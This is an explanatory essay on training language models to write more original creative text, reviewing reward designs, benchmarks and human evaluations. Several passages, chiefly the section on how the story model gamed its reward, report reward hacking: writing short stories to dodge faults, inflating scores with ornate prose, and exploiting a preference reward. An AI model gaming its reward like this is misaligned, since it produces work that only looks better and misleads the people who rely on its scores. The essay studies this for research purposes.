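The rubric has no criterion for originality itself. The closest is predictability, or whether an experienced reader could guess what comes next. The judge must ignore whether the premise is novel, so a predictable story told by a lighthouse gets no credit for its unusual narrator. The criteria for generic language and distinctive voice cover originality of wording.

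Predictability also has little nominal weight. Suppose a revision lowers a story's predictability penalty from 6 to 2 but raises its penalty for overwrought language from 3 to 8. The story loses a point overall, although it has become much less predictable. Because POLARIS adds the scores before GRPO compares the stories, the policy learns only from the totals.

### Adding a human story to each group

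GRPO provides little training signal when the scores in a group are similar, so POLARIS adds a published human story to each group of five model-written ones. The training data contained 1,388 human stories from 100 anthologies, and a language model reconstructed prompts from them.

The same judge scores the human story, but its score doesn't affect the group's average or standard deviation. Its training signal is

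signal = a × (human story's reward − average of the model's stories) / standard deviation of the model's stories

where a rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 training steps. If the model's stories average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the human story scores 0.70, the signal is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The model becomes more likely to write the human story, even though it may never have produced anything like it.

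In principle, this could teach the model originality that its own samples lack, but only if the judge gives the original human story a higher total. A strange story that the judge scores low would get a negative signal, and the model would learn to avoid it.

### Results and human readers

A different judge, GPT-5.4, scored the trained models on 180 new prompts. The last two columns below come from a separate rubric, EQ-Bench Longform, and show how serious each fault was on a scale from 0 to 20:

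| Model | Total on the training rubric | "Unsurprising or uncreative" | Purple prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5-9B | 18.5 | 8.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained to imitate the human stories | −60.6 | 16.4 | 2.1 |
| POLARIS | 52.1 | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

POLARIS halved the fault closest to a lack of originality. This is encouraging, but the result relies on a language model's judgment, and such models' ratings of originality in stories have often differed from people's. Claude Sonnet 5 rejudged five of the models on two other benchmarks, and POLARIS came second on both, as it had with the original judges. Its high rank on those benchmarks therefore doesn't depend on one company's judge.

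Most of the improvement came from the rubric reward. Ordinary GRPO with the same reward but no human stories reached 49.7. Adding human stories raised the total by 2.4 points overall and by 6.4 points on requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words. They also seemed to reduce generic language and predictability slightly further. Rajendhran and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Because they left tests of the other components to future work, the results don't show which criteria helped.

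Two people with editing or writing experience then rated 60 texts without knowing which model had written them. POLARIS won 67.5% of comparisons with the original model, counting a tie as half a win, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 80%. It was level with a Qwen model three times its size, at 51.2%. The readers often scored POLARIS higher than the larger model on "originality and risk", but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

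Their scores and comments show how originality and quality can differ. One reader gave a ghost story 5 out of 5 for originality and 4 overall, and called it "deeply creative". The other gave it 3 for originality and 1 overall, and called it "just bizarre". The first reader gave a wedding speech 4 for originality and 5 overall, but commented that "there is no originality between the outputs". The reader may have found the speech original before seeing how similar the models' speeches were, or may have rated its originality higher because they liked it overall.

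### How the story model gamed its reward

Rajendhran and colleagues found two ways stories could score higher without being better. One was to be short, which gave the judge fewer sentences to fault and sometimes inflated the score. The team added a penalty for missing the requested length. They also multiplied the reward by the square root of the fraction of that length the story reached, with a minimum multiplier of 0.15. Suppose a user asks for 4,000 words and gets a 2,000-word story that scores 65 points. Its reward would be 0.60 without these corrections. The length penalty lowers it to 0.27, and the multiplier lowers it further to 0.19.

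The other problem was purple prose. Models rewarded for the rubric's strengths began to write in an ornate, strained style, so the team added the criterion for overwrought language. The final model still scored 14.5 for purple prose, only slightly less than the original model, so the penalty probably kept training from making the style worse but did not fix it. Human readers complained of heavy jargon and prose that tried too hard. Originality scores are especially vulnerable to this problem because elaborate wording is an easy way to look original.

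Penalties for bad style can create the opposite incentive. The model trained only to imitate human stories wrote repetitive, incoherent text, but it got almost full credit for avoiding purple prose and forced metaphors because its wording was plain. Under EQ-Bench's usual weights, which count forced metaphors five times as much as other faults, it scored 41.9 and the original model scored 32.2. With equal weights, it scored 26.0 and the original model scored 42.6.

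Copying is another possible shortcut for a model trained on human stories, since a judge that doesn't recognise a published story may score it as original. To check for this, the researchers gave 500 prompts to POLARIS and compared its outputs with the training stories. None of the outputs shared a passage of 50 or more tokens with the matching story. When the researchers also supplied the story's opening and the reasoning text used in training, about 17% of outputs did, and 6 to 7% reproduced all 2,048 tokens tested. Copying therefore seems unlikely to explain the scores in normal use, but the model had memorised some of the stories.

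### Many criteria, one verdict

A reward model can consider several criteria without producing a separate score for each. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that reads two continuations of a story, writes an analysis of both and picks the better one. They describe the analysis as covering coherence, originality, emotional engagement and how well each continuation fits the outline and characters.

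Originality plays a smaller part in the training data than this suggests. Professional screenwriters compared over 4,000 pairs of stories but recorded only which story was better. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasons. The team kept the roughly 1,400 analyses in which Gemini agreed with the screenwriters regardless of which story came first. They used the remaining human-labelled pairs, along with other pairs on which several language models agreed, for reinforcement learning. The prompt for labelling stories automatically lists four general criteria: following the plot outline, consistent characters, logic and flow, and pacing. The labelling model also adds its own criteria for each task, which may include originality but don't have to.

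The story writer is trained on a single score for each story, which leaves out the rest of the reward model's analysis. For each prompt, the writer produces a group of stories, and the system picks one at random as the reference. The reference gets 0, and every other story gets +1 if the reward model prefers it to the reference and −1 if not. If the reference is the third best of five stories, the best two both get +1 and the worst two both get −1. One of the best two may be more original and the other may have better dialogue, but the scores don't reflect that difference.

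The reward model matched screenwriters' choices on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 54.1% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The screenwriters had chosen the better story overall, although Li and colleagues describe the result as agreement with "human creativity judgments". The pairs were also designed to differ in features such as dialogue, pacing and plot coherence, so a reward model could do well on them without measuring originality.

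People then compared the stories for 300 new prompts:

| Trained model compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A model trained with a Bradley-Terry reward | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

These wins are good evidence that the writer didn't merely learn to exploit its reward model, since people preferred the stories too. However, the wins measure overall preference. Annotators also rated creativity from 1 to 12, separately from coherence and engagement, but the results Li and colleagues present are win rates.

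One ablation replaced the new reward model with the Bradley-Terry model and kept everything else the same. People preferred the full version 62.7% of the time. A second ablation removed a rule that gives more weight to confident mistakes and hesitant successes, and less to confident successes. The full version won 58.9% of those comparisons, and training was less stable without the rule.

Li and colleagues credit the first result to the detailed analysis of several criteria. But the new reward model was also much more accurate than the one it replaced, which alone might have improved the stories. To isolate the effect of the criteria, the team would need to compare it with a reward model that reasons at similar length and is about as accurate, but judges only which story is better overall.

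## Comparing separate ratings with a single preference label

The CrPO and POLARIS experiments can't show whether separate human ratings of originality help, because neither used such ratings to train a model. To find out whether separate ratings are worth collecting, a developer would have to change the question that raters answer and keep everything else the same.

### The experiment that would settle it

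The developer could start with two answers to each of 2,000 prompts that leave room for originality. Half of the raters, picked at random, choose the better answer overall. The other half make two choices for each pair, one for originality and one for quality. Both groups choose between answers because having one group give scores instead could affect the result.

The groups also need equal paid time. If an overall choice takes two minutes and the two separate choices take three minutes together, raters can make 9,000 overall choices in 300 hours, or complete both separate choices 6,000 times. Each pair of answers then gets an average of 4.5 overall choices, or three choices on each property. Using three raters per pair in both groups would leave the longer form's extra time out of the comparison.

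The developer then trains policies on each set of labels, with the same starting model, algorithm and drift penalty. New raters judge the answers to new prompts, and each rater judges either originality or quality, never both. The results, on a scale from 0 to 4, might be:

| Training labels | Weight on originality | Originality | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall choice | None to set | 1.8 | 3.0 |
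| Separate choices | 0.2 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Separate choices | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

In these invented figures, separate labels with a weight of 0.2 beat the overall label on both measures, which would be good evidence for separate labels if the result held up over several training runs. At a weight of 0.5, the policy gained originality but lost quality. This result is harder to interpret because sampling more randomly from the policy trained on overall choices might have had the same effect.

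The developer should train a control policy on the same originality labels, shuffled between pairs. If it improves as much as the policy trained on the unshuffled labels, the benefit came from having a second training target, not from the raters' views on originality. The raters should also see several answers from each policy to the same prompt, so that they notice repetition.

### Labels that name and locate faults

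*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) makes a general case for more detailed labels, without reference to originality. According to the paper, raters can struggle to compare two answers reliably when each contains several kinds of fault, and a single reward for a long text gives the policy little information to learn from. The alternative is to record the type of problem in each part of the answer.

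For the bank account answer, a rater could mark only the false sentence. The policy could then learn to drop that sentence and keep the comparison, even though nobody had scored the answer for originality. Unlike an overall preference, this kind of label specifies both a criterion and a location in the text, so if it led to a better policy, either difference could be the reason. These labels also record faults, and an unoriginal answer may have no faulty sentence to mark.

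*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) adds preferences to HelpSteer2's attribute ratings, which lets researchers compare a model that predicts attribute scores with a Bradley-Terry model. But none of HelpSteer2's five attributes is originality, so even a perfectly matched comparison couldn't show what an originality rating adds.

### Training one reward model on both kinds of label

A developer doesn't have to choose between the two. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang and colleagues train one language model with two sets of outputs. One output gives an overall score, and the others predict attribute scores. The training loss adds the two usual losses together:

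loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected) + sum over attributes of (predicted score − rater's score)²

The overall preferences and the attribute ratings can come from different prompts and responses. Both losses train the same underlying model, so learning from one kind of label can improve its predictions of the other.

The paper's main theoretical result is that, under certain assumptions, a high overall score guarantees a minimum average attribute score:

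average attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε

Here c and ε are constants that depend on the data. The proof assumes that attribute scores, taken together, tend to rise with the overall score. This is plausible for helpfulness and correctness, but originality could fall as the overall score rises without violating the assumption. In the proof, each attribute's predicted score is a multiple of the overall score plus a remainder. Suppose the multiples for four attributes are 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the multiple for originality is −0.2. Their average is 0.3, so c is positive and the theorem applies. But if the remainders stay the same, an answer that scores one point higher overall scores 0.2 lower on originality.

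A second theorem says that joint training gives both sets of outputs a lower expected error than training either alone, once there is enough data. The experiments agree. The team combined 40,000 overall preferences from a collection called Unified-Feedback with HelpSteer2's ratings of about 20,000 responses. In a larger test, they combined 400,000 preferences with UltraFeedback's ratings of about 240,000 responses. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench:

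| Model and data | Overall output, trained alone | Overall output, trained jointly | Attribute outputs, trained alone | Attribute outputs, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, smaller set | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, larger set | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, smaller set | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, larger set | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

Joint training helped in every case, but the joint models also had more data than the models trained on one kind of label. The gains therefore show that attribute ratings are a useful addition to overall preferences, but they don't show that collecting attribute ratings instead would be a better use of the same budget.

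An appendix comes closer to a fair test. The team turned UltraFeedback's attribute scores into overall preferences by combining them, then trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the preferences, the attribute scores or both. The underlying judgements were the same in all three cases:

| Labels | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preferences | 89.1 | 40.7 | 45.2 | 36.7 | 52.9 |
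| Attribute scores | 70.3 | 46.1 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Both (overall output) | 88.4 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 49.6 | 56.4 |

Neither kind of label was clearly better on its own. The overall preferences had a higher average than the attribute scores only because they did better on ordinary chat and safety, while the attribute scores did better on hard chat and reasoning. Using both gave the highest average, even though the extra label contained no new judgements, so the improvement must have come from how the model trained. The ideal experiment therefore needs a control with shuffled labels.

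This test is far from conclusive. All three models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The ratings came from GPT-4, which was not asked for an overall preference or a rating of originality.

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on these rewards and scored them with a separate "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward, the gold score rose slowly and then fell, while the training reward kept rising. With the joint model, the gold score rose throughout. This suggests that attribute ratings make a reward harder to exploit. But the gold model was trained on overall preferences, so it would share any bias those preferences have against unusual text, and a policy could become less original without its gold score falling.

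### Creative texts without obvious faults

*Beyond Correctness* examines what reward models miss when they learn from overall preferences. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative texts. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, false statements or failure to follow the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest. The benchmark includes pairs for which at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

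WritingPreferenceBench has no separate originality rating. *Beyond Correctness*, the paper that introduced the dataset, describes one holistic score from 0 to 3. The separate creativity scores mentioned earlier come from the description in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, which is less reliable because it describes another paper's data.

Originality still has a large influence on the holistic score. A text gets 2 if it is competent but predictable, and 3 if it is original, fluent and engaging. In the median English pair, one text has a 3 and the other a 2, so many of the pairs probably reflect, at least partly, a difference in originality. An original but clumsy text doesn't fit any level of this scale.

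The paper tested ordinary reward models, which output only a score, and reasoning reward models, which write an analysis before they choose. Guessing would get 50%:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary reward models, average | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Best ordinary reward model (RM-Mistral-7B) | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B (reasoning) | 62.5% | 62.6% |
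| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (reasoning) | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The abstract gives 52.7% for ordinary reward models, which is an average over four models and two languages. It compares this with 81.8% for reasoning models, which is the best model's result in English. The three reasoning models average about 65% over both languages, still a clear lead. But the two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models differ by 25 points in English, so reasoning alone can't explain the best result.

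The ordinary models' average is also less informative than it looks. One of the four was built for mathematics, and its English scores in the results table are identical to those of a much larger model in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. RM-Mistral scored 62.6% on 1,200 pairs, well above chance, although the paper describes the group as a whole as indistinguishable from guessing.

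*Beyond Correctness* also emphasizes how much accuracy varies between genres, with one model scoring 81.8% on Chinese poetry and 21.7% on English scripts. However, nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which implies a sample of only 11 pairs. With so few pairs, the score of a model that guessed at random would have a standard error of 15 percentage points.

The pairs also did not fully control for length. The preferred English texts varied three times as much in length as the rejected ones, so some pairs must have contained texts of clearly different lengths.

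With these reservations, the study supports the view that ordinary reward models rely heavily on spotting errors and struggle when there are few to find. It does not show that separate originality ratings would fix this, because no model in the comparison was trained on them. Training a model on more overall preferences between good creative texts might improve it just as much.

### Stories chosen for their creativity

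That possibility has some support. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StoryRMB, a test of story preferences, and StoryReward, a reward model trained to predict them. Each of the test's 1,133 items has a prompt and four stories. The reward model has to pick the best story, so random guessing would score 25%.

Four language models first scored the machine-written stories on creativity, coherence, fluency, characterisation, relevance and overall quality. If the models' overall rankings agreed well enough, a majority vote decided the order and people checked it. Otherwise, people ranked the stories. The test also includes human-written stories for about 250 prompts.

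The team then worked out which property set each winner apart. For each property, they subtracted the average score of the three rejected stories from the winner's score. In this invented example, the overall winner would count as a creativity case:

| Property | Winner | Average of rejected stories | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Coherence | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Fluency | 9 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

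The creativity group has 292 items. A correct answer still means choosing the best story overall, so a model could answer correctly without detecting what was creative about the story. The creativity scores also came from language models, not people.

| Model | Creativity cases | Fluency cases | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 32.3% | 36.0% | 31.0% |
| ArmoRM | 48.8% | 56.4% | 49.7% |
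| Qwen3-8B, without extra training | 53.1% | 60.4% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| StoryReward, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 60.8% | 53.8% | 61.4% |
| StoryReward, based on Qwen3-8B | 78.8% | 74.2% | 75.0% |

ArmoRM, which predicts 19 separate attributes, did much better than the other existing reward models in the study, none of which got above 33% overall. This fits the idea that attribute ratings help even when originality is not among them. But ArmoRM was also trained on different data, so the attributes may not explain the gap.

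StoryReward is the more important result here, because it learned only from pairs with a chosen and a rejected story. Its roughly 100,000 pairs came from four sources:

- About 6,000 pairs matched human stories of a similar kind, and the more widely read one counted as better.
- About 30,000 set a human story against a version that a language model had deliberately made worse, for example by changing the ending.
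- About 10,000 set a continuation by a model that had seen the human author's version against one by a model that hadn't.
- In the rest, a language model chose between two machine-written stories.

With these labels, the Qwen version got 78.8% of the creativity cases right, compared with 53.1% for the model it was built from. A reward model can therefore learn from overall preferences to recognise many creative winners if the data contains enough good examples.

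The gain may not come entirely from judging creativity better. The human story always wins in the 30,000 rewritten pairs, so StoryReward could have learned to recognise human writing. Language models also chose the winners in about half of the training pairs and helped choose them in the test, so StoryReward's score could partly reflect their preferences. The team's other experiment avoids this second problem because people ranked the stories, 16 for each of about 100 prompts. StoryReward's pick ranked below a rival reward model's pick less than 30% of the time. But StoryReward was only selecting from finished stories, so the experiment doesn't show what a language model would learn from training on its scores.

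### Creativity as a shortcut to remove

Some researchers want the reward to depend less on features such as length and flattery, which can win raters over without making an answer better. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, call these features shortcuts. Their method is named PRISM but has nothing to do with the dataset of that name. It adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

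penalty = λ × sum over features of (correlation between reward and feature)²

A second term demands a larger gap between the chosen and rejected responses when they are similar on these features.

The list of features includes creativity. GPT-4o rates each text's "creativity and originality" from 0 to 10, and the penalty pushes the reward's correlation with that rating towards zero. The paper argues generally that shortcuts correlate with people's choices without reflecting what people want, and it develops the argument for length, tone and flattery. It gives no specific reason to think creativity is such a shortcut. The list also includes helpfulness, which few developers would want a reward to ignore. Creativity's place on the list is therefore weak evidence that it misleads reward models.

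Squaring the correlation also means that the penalty applies in both directions. If raters' liking for familiar text has produced a reward that falls as originality rises, the penalty will counteract that bias. But the outcome depends on how originality and quality are related in the data. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at ρ. A reward equal to quality, Q, then correlates with originality, N, even though it gives no credit for it. The simplest way to remove the correlation is to change the reward to

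Q − ρN

Before the correction, the reward was neutral toward originality. After it, the reward is lower for original answers if ρ is 0.5 and higher if ρ is −0.5. Ye and colleagues keep λ small, at 0.1 or less, so training may remove only part of the correlation.

The PRISM results don't show which effect occurred, because the paper doesn't report the reward's correlation with creativity or test the method without the creativity feature. PRISM reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size, and brought the reward's correlations with length, tone and flattery close to zero. Its penalty requires a creativity score for every response, so a developer who wants the reward to ignore originality still needs to measure it.

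### When a noisy originality label is worth its cost

The main practical objection to separate ratings is that reliable ones may take many raters, as HANNA's surprise scores suggest. The same money could buy more overall preference labels, or more reliable ones.

Cleaner data can make reward models much more accurate. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories, using upvotes as the label. They kept only pairs in which the more popular story had been posted later, so it could not have won by having more time to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs so that longer stories did not win more often. Their best reward models agreed with readers on 78% of test pairs. In a separate check, a smaller model trained on less carefully filtered sets of up to 1.03 million pairs levelled off at 65% to 70% accuracy.

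Whether a developer should buy more overall choices or a separate originality label depends on how much originality affects the overall choices. Suppose two answers are equally good, one is a standard deviation more original, and raters choose according to Q + aN. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that the more original answer wins. The last column estimates how many such pairs it takes for that answer's share of wins to be two standard errors above 50%:

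| Question | Probability that the more original answer wins | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better overall? (a = 0.1) | 52.5% | About 1,600 |
| Which is better overall? (a = 0.5) | 62.2% | About 60 |
| Which is more original? (unreliable raters) | 60% | About 100 |

If originality strongly influences overall choices, researchers can infer it from those choices with less rating effort than from a noisy separate question. If it has little influence, even poor originality ratings are far more efficient. If a is negative, originality counts against a text, and collecting more overall choices only reinforces the raters' bias towards familiar text.

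Fein and colleagues' stories seem closer to the case where originality strongly influences preference. When they read 50 pairs, they found the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. Readers who go to a forum for imaginative stories probably care more about originality than people who ask an assistant why the sea is salty. A separate originality label may therefore add least for fiction and more for explanations and advice, where readers welcome an original approach but it rarely decides which answer they prefer.

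### Can reasoning recover the criteria?

A reasoning reward model might make separate ratings unnecessary. It could learn from overall choices, then write that one answer is more original and the other more accurate before choosing between them. A developer would get the model's assessment of both criteria without asking raters about either.

The evidence on whether written reasoning improves accuracy is mixed. Reasoning reward models beat ordinary ones in *Rewarding Creativity* and, on average, in *Beyond Correctness*. But in *LitBench*, adding reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons for that model to imitate, so they may not have matched readers' own reasons for their votes.

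General-purpose language models that reason before answering had no advantage on WritingPreferenceBench either. OpenAI's o3 got 48.1% of the English pairs right, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't use extended reasoning, got 68.7%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Even high accuracy would not prove that a model had recovered the criteria. Suppose it correctly predicts that people will choose the stock answer about the salty sea, but explains that the bank account comparison is unoriginal, when the correct reason is the false claim. Overall labels would reward this explanation as much as the correct one, because they only record which answer people preferred. If the developer then used the model's remarks as an originality score, the policy would learn to avoid fresh comparisons.

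Agreement on existing pairs is also a poor guide to how a reward model handles new text. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then scored them with their reward model. People preferred the highest-scoring story in each set to the lowest-scoring one only 56.4% of the time, far below the model's 78% agreement on Reddit stories. The difference between the best and worst of 64 stories should have been easy to see if the scores closely matched readers' preferences.

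A developer can check a reasoning model's remarks about originality directly by comparing them with people's originality ratings. This takes far fewer ratings than training does. With 300 pairs, the developer could estimate the model's rate of agreement with people to within about six percentage points. In many of the pairs, the more original answer should be the worse one, so that a halo effect would show. If the model passes, most of the training data could be overall preferences. If it fails, the developer can add the same ratings to the training set, as in joint training, and collect new ones for the next check.
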